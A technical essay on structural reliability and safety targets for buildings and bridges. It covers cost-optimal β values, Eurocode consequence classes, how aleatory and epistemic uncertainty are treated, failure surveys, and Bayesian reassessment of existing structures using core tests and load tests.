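The larger the loss from failure, the lower the optimal failure probability and the higher the optimal β. More expensive safety measures have the opposite effect. The table shows this for a hypothetical building that costs €1 million and stands for 50 years.

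| Loss if the building fails | Cost of cutting P_f tenfold | Best yearly P_f | One-year β |
|---|---|---|---|
| €3 million | €10,000 | 1 in 35,000 | 4.0 |
| €30 million | €10,000 | 1 in 350,000 | 4.5 |
| €3 million | €100,000 | 1 in 3,500 | 3.4 |

A committee does not need to find the optimum exactly. In the first row, making the failure probability ten times lower than the optimum adds €10,000 to the construction cost and cuts the expected loss by €3,900, so the total cost rises by about €6,000, or 0.6% of the building's price. Making it ten times higher raises the total by about €29,000. A tenfold error towards too little strength therefore costs nearly five times as much as one towards too much, but the 1980 calibration weighted the two errors equally.

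The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group that advises code writers, set the targets in its *Target Reliability* using cost-benefit analysis of simple example structures. All the targets are for a one-year reference period.

| Relative cost of safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Normal | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
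| Small | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

The consequence class depends on the ratio of total cost (construction plus direct failure costs) to construction cost. A ratio below about 2 means minor consequences (farm buildings, masts), 2 to 5 moderate (offices, flats) and 5 to 10 large (hospitals, theatres, main bridges). Above 10, JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis if the loss is also large in absolute terms, and adds that the conclusion may be not to build the structure.

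The committee advises a lower target where load or resistance has a coefficient of variation above 0.40, as earthquake loads often do, because high reliability then costs too much. By the logarithmic formula, raising β by 0.5 takes about 7% more strength if load and resistance both have a coefficient of 0.10, but 29% more if the coefficients are 0.50 for load and 0.13 for resistance. This extra cost is a better argument for low earthquake targets than the one available in 1980, when those targets were based mainly on existing designs.

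Köhler's *Target Reliability II* also includes in the calculation an interest rate and a rate at which structures become obsolete. Both make future losses count for less, so a building with a short life justifies less spending on safety. Köhler (2024) argues in *Sustainability potential of safe structures* that codes address economic and environmental aims inefficiently or not at all. A price on carbon would raise the cost of extra material. If it doubled C₁ in the first row of the example, the best β would fall only from 4.0 to about 3.85. The drop would be smaller if the calculation also counted the carbon from rebuilding after a failure.

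### The Life Quality Index

If H includes deaths, someone has to put a money value on them. Jatin Nathwani, Niels Lind and Mahesh Pandey developed the Life Quality Index for such decisions in the 1990s, and Rackwitz later applied it to structures. In its usual form it is

L = g^q × e

where g is yearly income per person, e is life expectancy and q reflects how people divide their time between work and leisure. A safety measure is acceptable if it does not lower L, so the most that society should pay per person per year is

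(g ÷ q) × (Δe ÷ e)

With an income of €30,000, a life expectancy of 80 years and a q of 0.2, one extra day of life expectancy is worth about €5 per person per year.

An analyst can use such figures to derive society's willingness to pay for each life saved. Köhler uses this amount to set a lower limit on safety, separate from the economic optimum. Suppose this amount is €3 million, and five people would die if the building in the first row failed. Replacing H with €15 million gives a minimum one-year β of 4.4, which overrides the economic optimum of 4.0. If the expected number of deaths is 0.1, the minimum is 3.4 and the economic optimum applies.

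*Target reliabilities for key members in building structures* objects that this use of the index can permit higher risks to life than current practice does. For members whose failure could kill many people, the paper instead infers yearly targets from the risks already accepted under the Eurocodes. This is prudent, but it again carries any errors in current practice into the targets.

Another problem with the formula is that the acceptable payment is proportional to income, so a poorer country with the same building costs would get a lower target. The index also adds up gains and losses across society, although the owner may save the money while the tenants bear the risk. A limit on individual risk would protect the tenants, so the two criteria work better together.

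### The Eurocode classes

The Eurocodes turn these considerations into consequence classes, which group structures by the harm their failure would cause. The table gives the first-generation reliability targets and the factor K_FI, by which designers can multiply the partial factors on unfavourable loads.

| Class | Example | β, 50 years | Failure probability, 50 years | β, one year | Load multiplier |
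|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC1 | Farm storage building | 3.3 | 1 in 2,100 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| CC2 | Office building | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| CC3 | Concert hall | 4.3 | 1 in 117,000 | 5.2 | 1.1 |

The classes are broad. *Steel Buildings in Europe* puts flats of five to 15 storeys in the upper part of CC2, so they have the same β of 3.8 as a small office. JCSS places high-rise buildings in its highest class. In Denmark, people have been unsure which class a building belongs to, both in design and when authorities process applications, according to Danish Standards' *Consequences classes for building structures* (2021). Its successor, Danish Standards' *DS/INF 1990*, gives no weight to whether a structure would show warning signs before it fails, but JCSS recommends a higher target for members that would collapse suddenly.

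EN 1990:2023 added a consequence class at each end of the scale, CC0 and CC4. The draft sent out for comment, CEN's *prEN 1990 Eurocode Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2020), uses CC4 for extreme consequences, which the Eurocode rules do not entirely cover, and CC0 for very low consequences, where designers may use other rules. Suspended ceilings and similar non-structural parts can belong to CC0. The more severe of the human and economic consequences determines the class.

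The first generation presented 3.8 as a recommended minimum, but Formichi calls it the central reference value, and the argument for keeping the present partial factors is that designs reach it on average. The difference matters because the 810 designs described earlier came close to 3.8 on average under the default load combination, but many of them fell below it.

### One year and 50 years

A β has no meaning without a reference period, because a structure has more chances to fail in 50 years than in one. If failures in different years are independent, surviving 50 years means surviving one year 50 times in a row:

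Φ(β₅₀) = Φ(β₁)⁵⁰

A one-year β of 4.7 corresponds to a failure probability of 1.3 in a million. Over 50 years the probability grows to 65 in a million, which corresponds to a β of 3.8. The other two Eurocode pairs match less well, since 4.2 converts to 3.2 and 5.2 to 4.4.

The assumption of independence between years is weak because only some uncertainties, such as wind and traffic, vary from year to year. A beam's concrete quality, its self-weight and the error in the calculation model stay the same. If these constant uncertainties were the only ones, the structure would fail at once or never, and the one-year and 50-year β would be equal. A 50-year β of 3.8 can therefore correspond to a first-year β between 3.8 and 4.7.

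de Vries and colleagues calculated the effect for a concrete bridge with a 50-metre span, where self-weight made up 70% of the load. Dutch rules for new bridges require a β of 4.3 over 100 years. Independence would make that 5.2 in each year, but the lowest yearly value was 4.9, in the bridge's first year. That year accounts for roughly one-twentieth of the failure probability of the whole century. The risk then falls, because bridges that survive are more likely to be strong ones. The calculation assumes no deterioration and no growth in traffic, either of which can reverse the trend.

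For this reason, de Vries and colleagues prefer yearly targets. A deteriorating bridge could meet a lifetime target despite being unacceptably dangerous in its last few years, because its many earlier years were safe.

### Comparing the Eurocodes, JCSS and ASCE 7

ISO 2394, *General principles on reliability for structures*, provides a framework instead of detailed design values. According to Köhler, its table of one-year reliability targets is the same as the one JCSS uses. The American standard, ASCE 7, sorts buildings into four risk categories, from barns (I) through ordinary buildings (II) and large assembly halls (III) to emergency hospitals (IV).

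The next table puts all the targets on a 50-year basis. The JCSS values are for a normal cost of safety, and their conversion assumes that failures in different years are independent. The ASCE 7 values exclude earthquakes and apply to failures that are not sudden and do not spread.

| Consequences | Eurocodes | JCSS and ISO 2394 | ASCE 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Ordinary | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
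| High | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.25 (III), 3.5 (IV) |

ASCE 7 raises the target reliability index for an ordinary building from 3.0 to 3.5 if the failure would be sudden, and to 4.0 if the damage would also spread widely.

Comparing the reliability targets of two codes does not show which buildings are safer, because the specified loads and the assumed distributions also differ. The targets in the table would allow an ordinary American building to fail 19 times as often as a European one. Yet for a steel beam with equal permanent and live load, the American rules require a nominal strength of 1.56 times the total load, while the default Eurocode combination requires only 1.43 times.

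The conversion explains part of the gap between the Eurocodes and JCSS. The Eurocode one-year β of 4.7 allows about a tenth of the failure probability allowed by the JCSS value of 4.2, but a building that meets 3.8 over 50 years usually has a first-year β below 4.7. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* also finds the yearly requirement conservative, and reports that average 50-year indices generally exceed the target, although a substantial share of designs fall short.

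### What a load multiplier of 1.1 achieves

Moving from CC2 to CC3 should raise β by 0.5, yet the designer only increases the loads by 10%. In the logarithmic formula, this adds

ln 1.1 ÷ √(V_R² + V_S²)

to β. The result is 0.5 only when the combined scatter is 0.19. For the heavy and light roofs from the first section, with the scatter of steel beams for resistance, the gain is 0.58 and 0.43. For a member that carries only snow, it is 0.33. The failure probability of that member falls to about a quarter of its former value, instead of the ninth or so that the targets imply. It would need a multiplier of about 1.16.

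The objection to the multiplier is therefore correct for light structures under variable loads, though the shortfall is modest compared with the existing spread within one class. ASCE 7 avoids much of the problem for wind by using a separate map for each risk category. The maps are based on return periods of 300, 700, 1,700 and 3,000 years, so the extra margin reflects how extreme the local winds can be.

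Countries can also change the multipliers. In at least one load table, the Danish national annex, Bygningsreglementet's *DS/EN 1990 DK NA:2024* (2024), uses 1.1 for CC3 and 1.0 for both CC2 and CC1, so low-consequence structures get no reduction.

Codes can also require stricter supervision for higher consequence classes. In the CEN draft, designers and builders check their own work in CC1. CC2 adds normal independent checking and inspection, and CC3 requires an extended form of both, as well as better qualified designers. Each country decides what these levels involve in practice.

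Checking can prevent the gross errors that the calculated β leaves out. If actual failures are ten times as frequent as calculated ones, as Beckmann estimated, errors cause nine failures for every calculated one. A multiplier that raises β by the full 0.5 then prevents about 0.9 of those ten failures, and catching one error in ten prevents the same number. Supervision therefore looks like the better investment for a concert hall. However, nobody can state its effect as a change in β, and extra strength also makes some errors harmless, so a code has good reason to require both.

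### Measuring how badly a structure fails

In the calculation of β, a beam that is 1% too weak and one that is 50% too weak are both simply failures. Leblouba, Barakat and Awad (2025), in *A Severity-Aware Reliability Index for Risk-Informed Structural Design*, propose measuring the average shortfall as well. With g as the safety margin, negative at failure, their expected failure deficit is

E_f = average of −g over all cases in which g < 0

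Two simulated structures each had a failure probability of about 1% and a β of 2.33. In one, the load had a small chance of coming from a much more extreme distribution. When that structure failed, its average deficit was 2.08, about twice the other's 1.01.

Leblouba and colleagues divide the deficit by the standard deviation of g to get a relative deficit. Their index, β_S, is the β at which a normally distributed margin would have the same relative deficit. In their case study of a member under dead and live load, 0.05% of the live loads came from a much heavier group. The ordinary β was 3.74, but β_S was only 1.28. When the relative deficit exceeds about 0.80, no normal distribution with a positive β matches it, so the index is undefined. They treat this as a warning of extreme severity.

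The deficit is useful, but the index β_S is harder to defend. It depends only on the relative deficit, although Leblouba and colleagues present it as combining frequency and severity. Two structures with failure probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in a million can therefore have the same β_S. The case study also multiplies the actual loads by the design factors of 1.2 and 1.6, so most of its "failures" are members that would have remained standing.

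A shortfall in strength is also a poor measure of harm. A brittle column that is 5% too weak may bring down a full concert hall, while a ductile beam with a larger shortfall may only sag. The shortfall could help an engineer compare two designs for the same building, but the consequence class would still have to account for the people inside.

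## Random variation, lack of knowledge and what a failure probability means

Every calculated β mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Engineers call random variation aleatory, a word that TU Delft's *Uncertainty Classification* traces to the Latin for rolling dice. The greatest snow load, for example, differs from winter to winter, however much engineers know about snow. They call lack of knowledge epistemic. The error of a strength formula mostly belongs to this second kind, because nobody has tested enough members like the one in question.

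*Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual account, in which aleatory uncertainty is a property of the structure that no amount of data can reduce, and epistemic uncertainty belongs to the observer. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) instead draws the distinction within the model. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise.

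Under their definition, the uncertainty about a quantity can change from aleatory (random variation) to epistemic (lack of knowledge). The uncertainty about a beam's concrete strength is aleatory while the beam is only a design, because the contractor has not yet mixed the concrete. Once the beam is built, its strength is a fixed value that an engineer could measure from drilled samples, so the uncertainty is epistemic. Analysts at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had similar trouble with the categories in a nuclear safety study whose inputs were nearly all fixed quantities. They mention a common view that the ambiguity matters only if it affects decisions.

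Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen think it often does affect them, because several members can share the same ignorance.

### Shared ignorance and spare members

Suppose a structure has 100 members, each with a β of 3, and collapses if any one of them fails. Engineers call this a series system, and a chain is the simplest example. Each member has a failure probability of 0.135%. If the uncertainties are independent, the chance that at least one member fails is

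1 − (1 − 0.00135)¹⁰⁰ = 12.6%

If all the uncertainty comes from one unknown that affects every member equally, either all the members fail or none does. The chance of collapse is then only 0.135%.

The effect is the opposite for a parallel system, which collapses only if all its members fail. With two independent members, the probability of collapse is 0.00135², or about 1.8 in a million. With fully shared uncertainty, it is 1.35 in a thousand, the same as for one member.

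Real members fall somewhere in between. *System Reliability* (Haukaas, 2024) shows that the first-order calculation needs only the β of each limit state and the correlations between the limit states. If half the variance of each member's safety margin comes from a common source, the correlation between any two margins is 0.5.

| Variance that the members share | 100 members in series | Two members in parallel | β of the parallel pair |
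|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 1.8 in a million | 4.6 |
| Half | 5.6% | 82 in a million | 3.8 |
| All | 0.135% | 1,350 in a million | 3.0 |

Sharing half the variance makes the pair 45 times as likely to fail as it would be under independence. An engineer who treats a formula's error as independent from one member to the next will therefore be too pessimistic about the chain, which is only wasteful, and far too optimistic about the spare member.

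Dependence can also arise without ignorance, as when one storm loads every member at once. The storm load appears explicitly in every member's equation, but analysts can easily mistake a formula's error for ordinary scatter. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that analysts may overlook the dependence if they model the character of the uncertainty incorrectly.

The figures for the pair also leave out the transfer of load to one member when the other breaks. Codes mostly check members one at a time and ignore such effects. Teichgräber proposes an additional partial factor for redundancy, based on a model of load-sharing members that includes the correlation among them.

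The argument also applies to whole structures. Among 10,000 roofs with a β of 3, the expected number of failures is 13.5 however much uncertainty they share. The actual number will usually be between 7 and 21 if the roofs are independent, but it will be either zero or 10,000 if they share all their uncertainty. At Ferrybridge, one gale brought down three cooling towers designed by the same method, which suggests that the towers shared more of their uncertainty than their designers are likely to have assumed.

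Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's other example concerns the dependence between failures in different years, which also complicates the conversion between one-year and 50-year targets.

### One β or a range

Li and colleagues use a member with a mean resistance of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, under a load with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. Resistance and load are both normally distributed, so the reliability index β is 30 ÷ √116, or 2.79, and the failure probability calculated from these estimated means and standard deviations is about 1 in 370.

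Suppose the mean resistance is itself uncertain, with a standard deviation of 5. An engineer could report any of the following.

| Form of the result | β | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimates, taken as exact | 2.79 | 1 in 370 |
| One value, averaged over the uncertain mean | 2.53 | 1 in 170 |
| A distribution (central 90%) | 2.02 to 3.55 | 1 in 46 to 1 in 5,200 |
| An interval, if the mean could be anything from 40 to 60 | 1.86 to 3.71 | 1 in 32 to 1 in 9,800 |

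The averaged probability is about twice the best estimate, because a mean below the expected value raises the failure probability by more than a mean equally far above it reduces that probability. Fuzzy probability replaces the single interval with nested intervals, from the most plausible values to the widest defensible ones, so an engineer can see how quickly the range of results widens as ignorance grows. Li and colleagues point out that, unlike distributions, neither intervals nor fuzzy sets have a built-in way to incorporate new data.

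One view is that analysts should keep random variation and lack of knowledge apart, because mixing them can bias the analysis and mislead its readers. Vrouwenvelder prefers to treat both alike, so that an engineer can combine them in one coherent decision. For a decision about a single structure, he seems to be right, because the expected loss depends only on the average failure probability. The spread around that average becomes important when somebody could pay for more information, or when many structures share the same unknown.

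Separating the two kinds of uncertainty also has a drawback, because the range depends on how the analyst labels each variable. Suppose the load in the example is the weight of finishes that nobody has measured. An analyst might reasonably treat its standard deviation of 4 as lack of knowledge instead of random variation. The central 90% of failure probabilities then runs from 1 in 39 to about 1 in 40,000, although the member is the same and the averaged probability is still 1 in 170. *On the separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* (2016) similarly warns that readers may misinterpret the upper and lower bounds from simulations that put the two kinds of uncertainty in separate loops.

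Codes use the averaged failure probability. A committee that adds the squares of the coefficients of variation for material, dimensions and formula treats lack of knowledge about the formula as if it were random variation in the steel. This is reasonable for one member, but no one can tell from the final factor how much of the uncertainty all the members share.

### Frequency, belief or a nominal measure

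The most natural reading of a failure probability is as a frequency. A paper in *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* describes reliability in this sense as the long-run proportion of systems that meet their requirement when many go into service. It adds that the inputs may then have to contain only aleatory uncertainty. Structural codes do not meet that condition, because their coefficients of variation include judgements about formulas, workmanship and sites.

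Vrouwenvelder considers the frequency interpretation "not meaningful" in structural reliability, because engineers lack the data for objective figures. He says the field generally adopts the Bayesian one, in which a probability is a degree of belief. Under this interpretation, a β of 3.8 over 50 years means that an informed engineer would regard failure in that period as about as likely as drawing the one marked ball from among 14,000.

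A belief of this kind is hard to check against experience. It implies about seven failures among 100,000 similar members. If the errors were independent, 70 failures would refute it. But if all the members were designed with the same formula, there could quite possibly be 70 failures or none, and either result would be close to a single observation of how good that formula is.

Many engineers therefore make more modest claims about the calculated failure probability. Galambos called calculated reliability notional, and Beck, Gomes and Bazan (2012), in *On the robustness of structural risk optimization with respect to epistemic uncertainties*, use the term nominal failure probabilities, which depend on the analyst as well as the structure. A nominal β is useful for comparing designs, provided they are assessed under the same assumptions. Hickey and Langley (2022), in *Alternative metrics for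 design decisions*, describe a compromise favoured by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, which treats probability as a frequency or a degree of belief, depending on which fits the situation.

On the nominal view, a target β depends on the calculation's probabilistic format, meaning its prescribed distributions and models, as Ditlevsen argued in *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design* (1997). Designs that are equally reliable in one format are not equally reliable in another.

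The earlier formulas show how large this effect can be. Suppose an engineer uses the logarithmic formula to design two members for a β of 3.8. The coefficient of variation of resistance is 0.13 for both members, while that of the load is 0.10 for the first and 0.26 for the second. Their mean resistances are then 1.86 and 3.02 times their mean loads. Another engineer, who assumes normal distributions, calculates a β of 3.3 for the first member and 4.3 for the second. This makes the first member over 50 times as likely to fail as the second, although the logarithmic formula rates them equally safe, and no affordable test programme would show which engineer is right.

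Ditlevsen found that economic reasoning does not remove the problem. A committee can assume that existing designs are optimal and work backwards to the cost of failure that would make them so, but two roughly equally justifiable formats can give costs that differ by several orders of magnitude. He concluded that the profession should prudently choose one format as the standard reference for constant reliability, along with formal values for the cost of failure. In the meantime, he thought calibrating to existing practice was the only practicable and politically reasonable way to set the target.

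This is a strong argument against quoting β = 3.8 on its own, as codes and engineers often do. It matters less for calibration, where much of the error in the distributions cancels.

Even as a degree of belief, a code's β is conditional on the structure having been designed and built without gross errors. An engineer who knew the record of real failures would not believe that every structure meets this condition.

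### What surveys of failures count

Beckmann and Galambos both attributed most actual failures to errors. Such judgements draw on experience and on surveys of collapses. *Holistic approach in engineering design* (Björnsson, 2015), a thesis on bridge safety, reviews several of these surveys.

Matousek and Schneider in Zurich produced one of the most thorough surveys of structural failures. In 1976 they examined 800 failures from 1960 to 1976, of which half were of buildings, 7% were of bridges, and 94% occurred in Europe. Half of their information came from insurance files, 39% from published literature, and the rest from newspapers and other sources. Other surveys covered only bridges. Wardhana and Hadipriono studied 503 failures between 1989 and 2000, mostly in the United States, and Scheer studied 536 between 1785 and 2009.

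These samples are large but far from random. Björnsson explains that owners may keep failures quiet for fear of lawsuits or harm to their reputation, that near misses are rarely published, and that investigators find causes hard to identify and to tell apart. A collapse that kills many people is much more likely to enter a survey than a beam that sagged and had to be propped up.

Most surveys also do not count the structures that did not fail, so a share of failures cannot be converted into a probability. Björnsson cites one exception. An engineering journal listed 502 failures of railway bridges, mostly American, between 1879 and 1895, and Alfred Pugsley later estimated that one in 20 of the railway bridges then in existence had collapsed. That frequency would correspond to a β of only about 1.6.

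A high share of failures due to human error is partly what one would expect if partial factors work. Suppose that 90 of every 100 failures come from errors and ten from heavy loads or weak material. If better factors reduce the ten to five, the share due to errors rises from 90% to almost 95%, although errors cause no more failures than before. A high share is still good evidence that refining the factors further can prevent only a small part of the remaining failures.

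### Why a partial factor does not cover errors

Code writers derive partial factors from the variation among properly made members. An error such as a forgotten load or a missing reinforcing bar can be any size, and nobody knows the probability distribution of such errors.

The member from the earlier examples, with a mean resistance of 200 kN and a mean load effect of 100 kN, had a calculated failure probability of 1 in 4,900. Suppose that in one design out of 1,000 a mistake doubles the true average load effect. Half of the affected members fail, which adds 1 in 2,000 to the overall failure probability, more than twice the calculated value. Making every member 10% stronger would cut the calculated value to about 1 in 90,000 and the part due to mistakes to about 1 in 4,200. If the mistake tripled the load effect instead, the extra strength would make almost no difference, because practically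 every affected member would fail either way.

The benefit of a larger factor depends on how large human errors tend to be, and a committee cannot calibrate a factor for them without that information. Vrouwenvelder reports that methods for analysing human reliability are making progress but are still far from a meaningful link with structural reliability. He writes that quality assurance and reliability analysis are carried out separately.

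He also lists hazards that designers overlook as a cause. He judges that completely unforeseeable hazards are very rare, and that forgotten, neglected or underestimated ones matter more. Engineers deal with overlooked hazards through robustness, which means arranging a structure so that local damage, whatever its origin, does not spread to total collapse. In 1968, local damage spread into a much larger collapse at Ronan Point, a 22-storey block of flats in London. Robustness often relies on spare members, which protect much less if they share the fault that caused the damage.

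### Safety factors beside probabilistic design

If much of the danger lies outside the calculation, perhaps engineers should not base the whole safety margin on it. Doorn and Hansson (2011) defend this position in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*. They accept that probabilistic analysis is useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of safety measures, but they think that in most applications uncertainty prevents it from giving an objective probability of failure or value of damage. They therefore consider safety factors indispensable against dangers that have no meaningful probability estimate, and see the two approaches as complementary. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, had already described coping with such dangers as one of the purposes of safe design.

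In *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, Clausen and Cantwell offer a more modest defence of safety factor rules as a method for reaching a decision from incomplete data, not a test of whether the decision is right. Such rules remain in use partly because they are simple and partly because people often cannot, or will not, wait for more data before deciding.

Vrouwenvelder argues that missing data are no reason to withhold a probability, because a degree of belief does not need to be objective. He writes that the Bayesian approach should, in principle, be able to deal with every uncertainty involved. Someone who chooses a safety factor of 2.0 over 1.7 to guard against the unknown is also judging how likely and how severe the unknown is, but without recording that judgement.

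In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. Vrouwenvelder concedes that engineers still rely on quality assurance and robustness as well as calculation, and modern partial factors are safety factors that committees have checked against probabilities. The two sides still disagree about whether a code should keep some margin that no calculation supports.

Doorn and Hansson have a good case for keeping safety factors where the unknown danger resembles a moderate overload or a moderate loss of strength, as when a mistake doubled the load. Their case is weaker for other kinds of danger. A larger factor on snow, for example, does little to protect a bridge column from a lorry. A probabilistic study can reveal more about such dangers than the rule does. Björnsson simulated lorry impacts using Swedish traffic measurements and accident statistics, and found that a circular concrete column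 designed for the equivalent static load in the Eurocode was not safe enough. For accidental hazards like this, he recommends a separate risk assessment for each bridge, alongside the code, but he is sceptical of attempts to express robustness as a single number.

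## Reassessing existing structures with new data

A designer has to assume how strong a beam's concrete will be. Once the beam is built, an engineer can drill cores (small cylinders of concrete) from it and crush them to measure their strength. The beam has also carried loads for some years, which makes very low strengths less likely. But its steel may have rusted, or its owner may want to put heavier loads on it.

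Strengthening an existing structure also costs far more than designing the same strength into a new one. A designer can specify a few extra reinforcing bars, whereas strengthening an old floor may mean moving people out, propping the floor and breaking open the ceiling. Steenbergen and Vrouwenvelder (2010), in *Safety philosophy for existing structures and partial factors for traffic loads*, therefore consider it uneconomical to make every existing building and bridge comply fully with the codes for new ones.

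### Updating a strength with test results

Engineers combine old and new information with Bayes' rule. For an unknown mean strength μ, it is

updated probability of μ ∝ probability of the test results if μ is true × prior probability of μ

The prior probability describes what the engineer believed before the tests, based for example on old drawings or similar buildings. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to".

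Suppose the drawings suggest a mean concrete strength of 30 MPa, with a standard deviation of 4 MPa because the true mean is uncertain. Strength also varies from place to place within the structure, with a standard deviation of another 4 MPa. If everything is normally distributed, n cores with an average of x̄ give

1 ÷ s″² = 1 ÷ s′² + n ÷ σ²

m″ = s″² × (m′ ÷ s′² + n x̄ ÷ σ²)

where m′ and s′ are the prior mean and its standard deviation, m″ and s″ are the updated ones, and σ is the scatter within the structure. Because s′ and σ are equal here, the prior information counts for as much as one core. Six cores averaging 34 MPa therefore give an updated mean of (30 + 6 × 34) ÷ 7, or 33.4 MPa, with a standard deviation of 1.5 MPa.

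The strength at any one place still has a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 4²), or 4.28 MPa, compared with 5.66 MPa before the tests. The next table gives the reliability index β if the loads cause a stress with a mean of 15 MPa and a standard deviation of 3 MPa.

| | Mean strength (MPa) | Standard deviation (MPa) | β | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 30.0 | 5.66 | 2.34 | 1 in 105 |
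| Six cores averaging 34 MPa | 33.4 | 4.28 | 3.53 | 1 in 4,800 |
| Six cores averaging 26 MPa | 26.6 | 4.28 | 2.22 | 1 in 75 |

The last row shows that better knowledge can lower β. The tests reduce the scatter as much as in the row above, but the concrete is weaker than expected. β falls if the cores average less than about 26.8 MPa, and before drilling the chance of that is 23%.

Averaged over all possible core results, the failure probability remains 1 in 105. Testing helps because the owner can strengthen the structures that turn out weak and leave the others alone. This works only if the engineer takes cores from representative places and uses the unfavorable results too.

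### Updating on an event

Some information concerns an event rather than a measured strength, such as a bridge surviving a heavy lorry or an inspector finding no crack. For a failure F and an observed event E, Bayes' rule becomes

P(F given E) = P(F and E) ÷ P(E)

The resistance and load effect of the member from the earlier examples are normally distributed, with means of 200 kN and 100 kN and a standard deviation of 20 kN each. If the member carries a test load of 170 kN, that rules out every resistance below 170 kN. The table shows how much different kinds of survival change the member's estimated reliability over the next reference period, assuming that it has not weakened.

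| Evidence | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 4,900 |
| Survived an earlier reference period, loads unrecorded | 1 in 5,100 |
| Survived a known load of 130 kN | 1 in 5,600 |
| Survived a known load of 170 kN | 1 in 88,000 |

Long service under ordinary loads is weak evidence of extra strength. It is better evidence that the design has no gross errors, because a member whose designer forgot half the load would often have failed already. A severe load test is much better evidence of strength, but a test at 170 kN would break about one in 15 members of this kind. The result also loses value with time. If corrosion later removes 10% of the strength, the test guarantees a strength of only 153 kN.

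The calculation can include inspection results in the same way. Suppose a weld has a 10% chance of being cracked, and an inspector finds 80% of cracks. If the inspector finds nothing, the chance of a crack drops to 0.02 ÷ 0.92, or 2.2%. Some chance remains because the inspector misses one crack in five.

CEN's 2024 draft of a standard for existing structures treats inspection information as a notional limit state. An engineer might define h as the depth of a crack minus the smallest depth that the inspector can detect. A negative h means that the inspector finds nothing, just as a negative safety margin g means failure. The updated failure probability is the chance that g and h are both negative divided by the chance that h is negative, and ordinary reliability methods can calculate both.

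A measurement is harder to treat this way, because the chance that six cores average exactly 34 MPa is zero. Straub and Papaioannou found a way around this in *Bayesian updating with structural reliability methods* (2015). They add an artificial random number p, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and define

h = p − cL

L is the likelihood, which measures how well a trial value of the unknown explains the data. The constant c scales L so that cL never exceeds 1. A computer draws trial values from the prior distribution and keeps those for which h is negative. It is more likely to keep values that explain the data well, so the kept values follow the updated distribution.

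In the core example, simple sampling always keeps a trial mean of 34 MPa, but it keeps a mean of 33 MPa 83% of the time and a mean of 30 MPa only 5% of the time. Overall, it keeps about a quarter of the trials. With ten unknown quantities, each measured equally well and independently, it would keep about one trial in 1.2 million, so nearly all the computation would be wasted.

But "h is negative" is now a rare event, and engineers already had efficient methods for those. Straub and Papaioannou used subset simulation, which approaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Its efficiency does not depend on the number of random variables, and they applied it to problems including a finite-element model of a building site whose soil varied from place to place. *Bayesian updating and model class selection with Subset Simulation* traces the approach to the standard rejection principle,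 which keeps or discards trial values. The result is only as accurate as the likelihood, so an engineer who overrates the accuracy of a test will get a precise but overconfident answer.

### Adjusted partial factors

Engineers rarely run such simulations for an ordinary floor, so they have to apply the updated statistics through partial factors. JCSS (2021) distinguishes fixed factors from those an engineer adjusts for an individual case. The adjusted factors depend on the target β, the sensitivity factor and the updated distribution.

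fib's *Partial factor methods for existing concrete structures*, known as Bulletin 80, provides two methods. The design value method calculates each factor afresh. For the six cores averaging 34 MPa, a target of 3.8 and the usual sensitivity factor of 0.8 give a design strength of

33.4 − 0.8 × 3.8 × 4.28 = 20.4 MPa

Dividing the characteristic strength (the 5% fractile) of 26.4 MPa by the design strength of 20.4 MPa gives a partial factor of 1.29, down from 1.62 before the tests. A smaller factor does not necessarily mean a safer member, because with cores averaging 26 MPa the factor also falls, to 1.44, even though β is lower than before the tests.

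The adjusted partial factor method starts from the factor for new structures and multiplies it by a correction. If only the target changes, from 3.8 to 3.3, and the resistance has a coefficient of variation of 0.166, the formula for lognormal resistance gives a correction of

exp(0.8 × (3.3 − 3.8) × 0.166) = 0.94

This lowers the concrete factor from 1.5 to 1.40. The method is quicker, but it keeps the rest of the original factor, including the allowance of 1.15 for weaker concrete in the finished structure. Cores taken from the structure already reflect that lower strength, so an engineer who tests them and keeps the full allowance counts it twice.

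A task group for the fib Model Code 2020 harmonised the adjusted factors with those for new design and supplied equations and tabulated values. However, Caspeele and Van Den Hende write in *Validation of the harmonized partial factor method for design and assessment* (2023) that engineers still lack a consistent way to assess existing concrete structures in practice.

### A factory that becomes a cultural centre

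*EN 1990-2 ‘Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design’* (Lang, 2025) gives a worked example in which new data reverse the result. An owner wants to turn a 1940s industrial building into a cultural centre with fixed seating. The building's concrete beams span 6 metres and are 5 metres apart.

The first calculation uses the standard factor of 1.15 and a reinforcement yield stress of 180 N/mm², taken from prior information. It gives the beams a design bending resistance of 151.8 kN·m, nearly a third less than the 223.1 kN·m required for the new use.

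The owner wants as little damage as possible and allows the engineers to take only one piece of bar. Four specimens cut from it yield at 301 to 312 N/mm², with a coefficient of variation of just 0.01. But four pieces of one bar say little about the other bars in the building. The updating procedure therefore raises the coefficient to 0.08 and lowers the characteristic yield stress from the sample's 299 to 260 N/mm². The average is 1.18 times this value, so the adjusted factor is

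exp(0.8 × 3.8 × 0.08) ÷ 1.18 = 1.08

The resistance rises to 233.3 kN·m, and the beams pass the bending check without strengthening. Most of the gain comes from the higher yield stress, but the beams would fail the check without the adjusted factor, because the standard 1.15 gives a resistance of only about 219 kN·m.

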